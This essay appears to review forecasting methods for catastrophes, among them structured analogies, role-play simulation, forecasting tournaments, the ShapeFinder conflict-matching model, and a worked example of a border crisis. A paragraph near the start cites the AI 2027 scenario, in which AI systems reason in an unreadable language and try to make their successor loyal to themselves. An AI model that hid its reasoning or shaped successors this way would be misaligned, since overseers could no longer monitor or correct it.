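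In the real debate, people who expected fast progress have more often been worried, so their record is a reason to trust them somewhat more. A person who understood where AI was going may also understand what it will do. But Todd's review warns against assuming this, because many forecasters who badly underestimated AI's abilities were right that output and employment would not have changed much by now. Bregman also asks why the world still feels fairly normal, and says the sceptics deserve some credit for this.

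The record matters more directly for people who were calm because they expected slow progress. Someone who gave a 5 percent chance of very capable AI, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it came, put the overall chance of such a catastrophe at 1 percent. If that person now thinks such AI is nearly certain, the estimate should be close to 20 percent, unless they have found new reasons to think it safe.

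The biologist J. B. S. Haldane took atomic weapons seriously as early as 1925 but was wrong about what would follow from them. Harper quotes him as writing that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from annihilation. People learned to use those forces within twenty years. A reader in August 1945 who trusted Haldane because he had taken the weapons seriously so early would have expected humanity to be destroyed, but it has survived for the eighty years since.

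Better evidence would come from forecasts about the steps between capable AI and disaster. *AI 2027* includes some of these. In its scenario, AI systems think in a language no human can read by autumn 2027, and researchers catch them trying to make their successor loyal to themselves, but the company continues anyway. If all this happens on schedule, Kokotajlo's account of the danger will deserve much more weight than his success in forecasting chatbots gives it. If AI improves as fast as he expects and none of this happens, his forecast of catastrophe should lose credibility even though his forecast of progress was right.

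## Procedures that use many past cases instead of one

People who argue about AI often rely on a single past event, such as the Manhattan Project or the first weeks of Covid-19. Some procedures instead require forecasters to find several cases and weigh them by a rule. Researchers have tested a few of these procedures against real outcomes, but rarely on anything like a catastrophe.

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells the story of a small team that worked with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on a decision-making course for Israeli high schools. Kahneman asked each member how long the team would need to prepare its proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with long experience of designing courses to think of similar teams. The man said that about 40 percent of them had given up and that none of the others had finished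 in under seven years. He also thought that this team was probably worse than average. The team took eight years. The man had known about the other teams when he gave his first estimate, but nobody had asked him about them.

### Structured analogies, step by step

Green and Armstrong designed a procedure for asking such questions routinely, which they call structured analogies. It has five steps.

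1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target case, if possible with a list of the ways it could turn out.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are to the target.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and says which of the target's possible outcomes is closest to what happened in it.
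5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers by a fixed rule.

The third step counters people's tendency to stop looking once they have an analogy that supports what they already think. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, it relied on a single comparison, with the Welsh port of Milford Haven. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

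In the fifth step, the forecast is derived from the expert's analogies by a rule instead of by the expert, on the theory that experts know useful things but are bad at combining them. In their main test, Green and Armstrong used the outcome of whichever analogy the expert had rated most similar. One expert considered a telephone company's hostile bid for a smaller rival and listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had gone through at about the price first offered, so that became the forecast. The forecast was wrong. The bidder, the American company Alltel, ended up buying only its rival's mobile phone business, as the expert's lowest-rated analogy had suggested.

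### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong emailed experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising the ones that had already happened, and threw out the answers of anyone who recognised them. This gave them 97 forecasts from structured analogies and 106 from experts using unaided judgment. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) forecast the same eight conflicts by having students act them out. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

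| Conflict | Chance | Experts, unaided | Experts, structured analogies | Students, role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Athletes' share of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
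| Water dispute between two countries | 33 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 | 62 |

Unaided experts did little better than chance, and using analogies raised average accuracy by 14 points. Two of the eight conflicts, the water dispute and the athletes' pay claim, account for about three-quarters of that gain. Across the other six, the average gain was under five points, and on the nurses' dispute experts did better without analogies.

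With only eight conflicts, luck could produce a gap of this size. Green and Armstrong's statistical test assumes that if the procedure made no difference, each conflict's gap would be equally likely to favour either method. The eight gaps could then fall in 256 equally likely ways. Of these, 11, or about 4 percent, give analogies an advantage at least as large as the real one, which matches the published P value of 0.04. The test is one-tailed, so it counts only results that favour analogies. Also counting equally large results against them would raise the figure to about 9 percent.

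Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They considered random assignment unnecessary because they were recruiting people for their expertise. Structured analogies took more work and fewer people agreed to do it, so those who did may have been keener or better informed, which could account for some of the 14 points.

None of the eight conflicts ended in a catastrophe. The closest was the water dispute, which Green identifies as a confrontation between Iraq and Syria in 1975. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun filling the reservoir, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and both armies massed on the border. Syria then let more water through. Eleven of the 12 forecasts from analogies were right about this outcome, compared with half of those from unaided judgment. The result is encouraging if the worry is that people overreact to troops on a border, but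 it doesn't show whether forecasters using analogies would have predicted a war that did come, because a procedure that always predicted a peaceful ending would have done just as well on this question.

### How many analogies, and whose

Experts who thought of at least two analogies were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who thought of one. Experts also did better when their closest analogy came from their own life or that of someone close to them. When experts had both advantages, 60 percent of their forecasts were correct, compared with 39 percent of all other forecasts. The 60 percent figure is based on only 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict. It is also the figure least likely to carry over to a catastrophe, since few people alive have been through a world war.

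General experience did not help. Experts with five or more years in conflict management were slightly less accurate than the others.

Green and Armstrong later tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies, such as choosing the outcome that the most analogies pointed to. These were right only 39 or 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rule that used each expert's closest analogy. The benefit of using many cases may therefore come more from having several to choose from than from averaging them, but a gap of six or seven points across eight conflicts is too small to settle this.

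Their scoring also counted only whether the forecast named the right outcome. A forecaster who treated each answer as certain would have been wrong 54 percent of the time, for an average Brier score of 0.54 on the chosen outcome. One who gave each answer a 46 percent chance would have had a better average of about 0.25. The closest analogy may be the best guide to which outcome is most likely, but a forecaster still needs a count of successes and failures to know how far to trust it.

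The rule also did slightly better than the experts who had supplied the analogies, whose own final forecasts were right 42 percent of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Only 25 percent of those forecasts were right, while the rule applied to the same analogies would have been right 45 percent of the time.

It matters that the cases are real. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) told some students to assume that there were 100 situations like the one described, and to say how many would end in each way. Other students picked the most likely outcome. Both groups were right 33 percent of the time. Imagining 100 cases makes people state their guess as a frequency, but it gives them no information about how real cases ended.

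### Acting the conflict out

Role-playing did better than analogies on seven of the eight conflicts, and almost as well on the water dispute. In what Green calls simulated interaction, students play the people in the conflict and negotiate with one another, and their decision is the forecast. Across 105 simulations, 62 percent matched what had happened. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, were right in 31 percent of their 101 forecasts, the same as students who guessed.

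Few people would have predicted this result. Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, mostly academics, students and professionals with an interest in conflicts, how accurate they expected each method to be. They typically expected 50 percent accuracy from the game theorists and 40 percent from the simulations.

Green and Armstrong suggest that conflicts are too complicated to think through alone, because the parties keep reacting to one another and changing as they do. A simulation lets those reactions happen, but somebody has to write the roles, so the organiser must already know who the parties are and what they are arguing about, as in a border dispute. Someone who fears a disaster but can't say what kind can't write those roles. Other researchers also need to repeat the result on other conflicts, because Green worked on both methods and tested them on the same eight.

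### Later tests by other researchers

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in a European country. One subsidised laptops for students, and the other taught parents about internet safety. The experts answered five questions, such as what percentage of eligible parents would complete the training.

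| Method | Experts | Average error, as a percentage of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 20 | 95.0 |
| Analogies | 20 | 87.0 |
| Delphi (anonymous forecasts, revised after feedback) | 10 | 69.4 |
| One group discussing analogies face to face | 5 | 43.3 |

Analogies reduced the error by 8.4 percent but increased it on two of the five questions. The experts also used a looser version of the procedure, in which they made the final forecasts themselves. They recalled only about one analogy each, so the study barely tested the use of many cases.

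The discussion group's error was 54 percent lower than that of unaided judgment, but this result comes from a single group of five highly expert people. Their individual forecasts, made before any discussion, already had an average error of about 64 percent, roughly a third lower than that of the unaided experts. Discussion seems to have reduced the error further, but one group is too few to show how reliably it would do so again.

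In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked business students to forecast the results of a disguised space mission. The methods differed in accuracy on only one question, which was how many of its scientific objectives the mission would achieve, with five bands to choose from. The students were right 23 percent of the time unaided and 27 percent with analogies, while groups of six or seven were right 57 percent of the time.

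The difference between 23 and 27 percent is probably meaningless. The exact percentages fit 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the apparent gain may come entirely from students dropping out between the two rounds. The 57 percent fits four groups out of seven. The same students used all three methods in turn over about a week and had internet access during the group meetings, so they could have improved because they had thought about the question for longer or looked things up.

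Neither study gives much reason to change the already uncertain estimate from the original eight conflicts. Both suggest that discussion helps, but Green and Armstrong found that experts who consulted colleagues were no more accurate (42 percent) than those who worked alone (44 percent).

### What the forecasting tournaments add

The best evidence for starting a forecast from a set of past cases comes from tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for well-defined political and economic events, and the organisers scored these forecasts once the outcomes were known.

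One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to training that took less than an hour. The training taught them, among other things, to find a comparison class and start from its base rate. In each of four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 12 percent better than those of the untrained forecasters.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence that training works than anything in the studies of analogies. But the course also covered averaging several estimates, updating on new evidence and avoiding common biases, so the result doesn't show which part of the training worked. In the first year, another group took a course on questioning assumptions and imagining the best and worst cases. That group improved by 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for those who learned about probabilities and base rates.

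In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written reasons from words such as "average", "last" and "ranged". Forecasters who used comparison classes more often tended to score better. The correlation was .18 among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament and .32 across 1,948 forecaster-years (one person taking part for one year) in the Good Judgment Project's data. Squaring these correlations shows that the use of comparison classes is associated with about 3 percent and 10 percent of the variation in accuracy.

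The correlations don't prove that using comparison classes made anyone more accurate. Forecasters chose what to write, and a person who looks up how often something has happened may also be more numerate or more patient. People who wrote more were also somewhat more accurate, and longer explanations were much more likely to contain a comparison class. The larger dataset also mixed untrained individuals with trained teams and superforecasters, whom the project had picked for their record. Training, teamwork and talent were all associated with better scores and more comparison classes, so they could account for part of the .32 correlation. Still, the results of the randomised training are consistent with the correlations.

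People in these tournaments usually did not compare the present with a case like 1938. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between June 20 and September 30, 2019. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un will do almost anything for attention when other leaders overlook North Korea. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expect the second approach to be more accurate in the long run. Here it pointed to the right answer, but only narrowly, because North Korea tested a medium-range missile on October 2, two days after the deadline.

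Someone who counts a government's launches has many cases of the same clearly defined act, and the record includes the quiet months as well as the busy ones. Someone who invokes 1938 has one case, which involved other governments and which they remember because of how it ended. Both might say they are learning from history, but the tournament results support only the first approach. The program detected the kind of language people use when they mention a comparison class, but it could not assess whether the class was a good one.

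Most tournament questions also closed within months. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as though a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, the specialists' advantage disappeared. The samples were small, but anyone's record on catastrophes is hard to judge because whether a single event happened can determine which forecasters look more accurate.

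### Matching past conflicts by computer

A computer can search far more cases than an expert can remember, without favoring the famous ones. Chadefaux (2021), in *A shape-based approach to conflict forecasting*, argued that researchers usually match conflicts on single values, which ignores the order of events. He instead used dynamic time warping to match whole sequences of monthly deaths.

Here is an invented example with four months of deaths in a present conflict and in two past ones.

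| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present conflict | 10 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Past conflict P | 10 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Past conflict Q | 20 | 20 | 40 | 70 |

The present conflict's monthly figures are 10, 10, 50 and 90, and those of past case P are 10, 50, 90 and 90. Compared month by month, they differ by 0, 40, 40 and 0, a total of 80. Past case Q differs from the present conflict by 10, 10, 10 and 20, a total of 50, so Q looks closer. But P went through exactly the same escalation as the present conflict, only a month sooner. Dynamic time warping allows for this by letting one month match several, as long as the order stays the same. It matches the present conflict's two months of 10 with P's single month of 10, the 50 with the 50, and the 90 with P's two months of 90, which reduces the total difference to zero. No such matching reduces Q's total, which stays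 at 50.

The program then checks what happened after each of the closest matches. If deaths fell in seven of ten cases, held steady in two and rose sharply in one, it can report these outcomes as three scenarios with chances of 70, 20 and 10 percent. *Pace map risk*, which describes a working model of this type, calls these continuations "Past Futures". A user can see which past conflicts produced the forecast and object if one seems irrelevant.

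Chadefaux found that his forecasts of monthly deaths had a lower mean squared error than the benchmark in a forecasting competition. Like the Brier score, this measure squares the gap between forecast and outcome. Thomas Schincariol, Chadefaux and Hannah Frank developed the idea into a model called ShapeFinder. *The Geometry of Instability* (Schincariol, 2026) reports that versions using only past deaths beat complex models with hundreds of variables.

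Schincariol's opening example pairs the start of the Second Congo War in 1998 with the start of the Bosnian War. In both, deaths rose, paused and then rose sharply. The causes had little in common, since one war followed the Congolese president's break with Rwanda and Uganda and the other followed Bosnia's declaration of independence. The wars were alike in how the violence developed, which is neither surface similarity nor structural similarity in the usual sense. This kind of likeness can help with prediction without explaining anything. However, two wars that both escalated can't show that a pause is a bad sign. To show that, the search also has to find wars in which the pause lasted.

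*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) extends ShapeFinder to maps divided into squares about 55 kilometres across. This version uses the earth mover's distance, which treats the deaths in each place and month as a pile of earth and measures the work needed to turn one pattern of piles into another. It was more accurate overall than the ensemble of models run by VIEWS, a leading early-warning system. Along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, seven squares had more than seven deaths each. VIEWS had predicted 19 such squares and ShapeFinder eight. This is only one example, and these counts don't show whether ShapeFinder identified the correct squares.

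These models are much better at predicting the course of existing violence than a new kind of disaster. Their records of deaths begin in 1989, so they include no world war. A country at peace has a row of zeros, like every other country at peace, so its record can't be used to identify the few that are about to be attacked. In late 2021, few people were dying in eastern Ukraine compared with what followed. The warning signs were Russian troop movements and demands, which a model based only on deaths would miss.

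### Why close matches are rare

Weather forecasters tried to use past cases long before political scientists did. The idea was to find a past day whose weather closely resembled today's and look up what happened next. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily measurements, taken at about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere, for pairs of similar days in different years. He found many rough matches but no close ones. Even the smallest differences between matched days doubled in about eight days, and he estimated that much smaller differences would double in two and a half days. Past days were therefore of little use for forecasting the coming weeks, even though meteorologists had better records than historians of crises have.

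Much of the problem comes from the number of features used to match cases. Suppose a forecaster describes crises by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there is an ultimatum, and each has a 50% chance of being present, independent of the others. The chance that a given past crisis matches on all ten is 1 in 1,024, so a list of 500 crises would contain about 0.5 matches on average. With five features there would be about 16 matches, but those crises could differ in every other way.

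ShapeFinder finds matches because it uses almost no information about a conflict except where and when people died. Someone who says that the present is just like 1938 has probably also left out the features that don't fit, without noticing. A forecaster who knows that all the matches are rough has a reason to use several, since their peculiarities may partly cancel out.

### A worked forecast of a feared crisis

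The following steps combine these methods for a forecaster worried about a particular crisis. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and some steps have much stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate |
|---|---|
| Write down the target, with a threshold and a date | No direct test, but nobody can score the forecast without it |
| List past cases by a rule, including quiet endings | Moderate for using several cases; the need for quiet endings follows from arithmetic |
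| Record likenesses and differences | Tested only as part of structured analogies |
| Derive a base rate | The strongest, from randomised training that also taught other things |
| Adjust it for the present case | Little that separates good adjustments from bad ones |
| Forecast the shape separately | None |

Suppose it is January 1, 2027, and one country has massed troops on a neighbour's border and claimed a province. The numbers in this example are invented. The forecaster first writes down a target specific enough to check, such as "fighting between these two countries will kill at least 1,000 people by June 30, 2027".

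The forecaster next lists every case that fits the rule, such as every crisis since 1918 in which a country massed troops on a neighbour's border and claimed some of its territory. The list should come from a database and not from memory, because people forget the crises that ended quietly. The forecaster should also ask a colleague who disagrees about the danger to look for missing cases. After that, nobody may drop a case because of how it ended. Suppose there are 20 cases, and three of them led to 1,000 deaths within six months. Munich would be one of the other 17, since the war came eleven months later.

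The forecaster then makes a table with a row for each crisis and a column for each feature that might matter, such as an ultimatum, an ally's promise to help or an earlier conquest by the same ruler. Ideally the person filling it in doesn't know how the crises ended, which is impossible for a case as well known as Munich but feasible for obscure ones. The table should also include features that set the present crisis apart, such as both countries having nuclear weapons when almost none of the past ones did.

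Three cases out of 20 give a base rate of 15 percent, close to Rao's figure of 17 percent for the share of crises since 1945 that became full-scale wars. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but if the list had given 60 percent, the forecaster should have suspected that quiet cases were missing.

The next step is to adjust the base rate for the current crisis, in which the country with the claim has issued an ultimatum. The same happened before two of the three wars and in five of the 17 other crises, so two of the seven crises with an ultimatum became wars, or 29 percent. A single error in the records could change this figure a lot. If an ultimatum was wrongly recorded before one of the wars, the true figure would be one in six, or 17 percent. A forecaster might reasonably settle on 22 percent, between the base rate and 29 percent. If the single closest case strongly suggests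 one outcome, Green and Armstrong's results are a reason to move the estimate slightly toward that outcome, but not to abandon the base rate.

The forecast also has to change as time passes. If the danger is constant and nothing has happened by the end of March, halfway through the period, the forecast should fall from 22 percent to about 12. The forecaster should decide in January what else would change the number, such as the troops going home or the neighbour's ally withdrawing its promise. Otherwise the forecaster may easily treat a quiet spring as proof that the danger is still building.

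The shape needs a forecast of its own, because three wars are far too few to show what form a fourth would take. The forecaster can use a wider set for this, such as all wars between neighbours, and should set aside a share for "something else" before filling in the familiar forms, since people give that entry too little. Suppose the result is this:

| If war comes | Chance, given war | Overall chance |
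|---|---|---|
| Mainly an invasion of the province | 60% | 13.2% |
| Mainly air and missile attacks | 25% | 5.5% |
| Something else | 15% | 3.3% |

A government that prepares only for an invasion of the province has therefore prepared for three-fifths of the danger. If there is no war by June 30, the forecast of 22 percent gets a Brier score of about 0.05, and the middle column gets no score. If there is a war, the 22 percent forecast scores about 0.61, and the forecaster can check separately whether they expected the right war.
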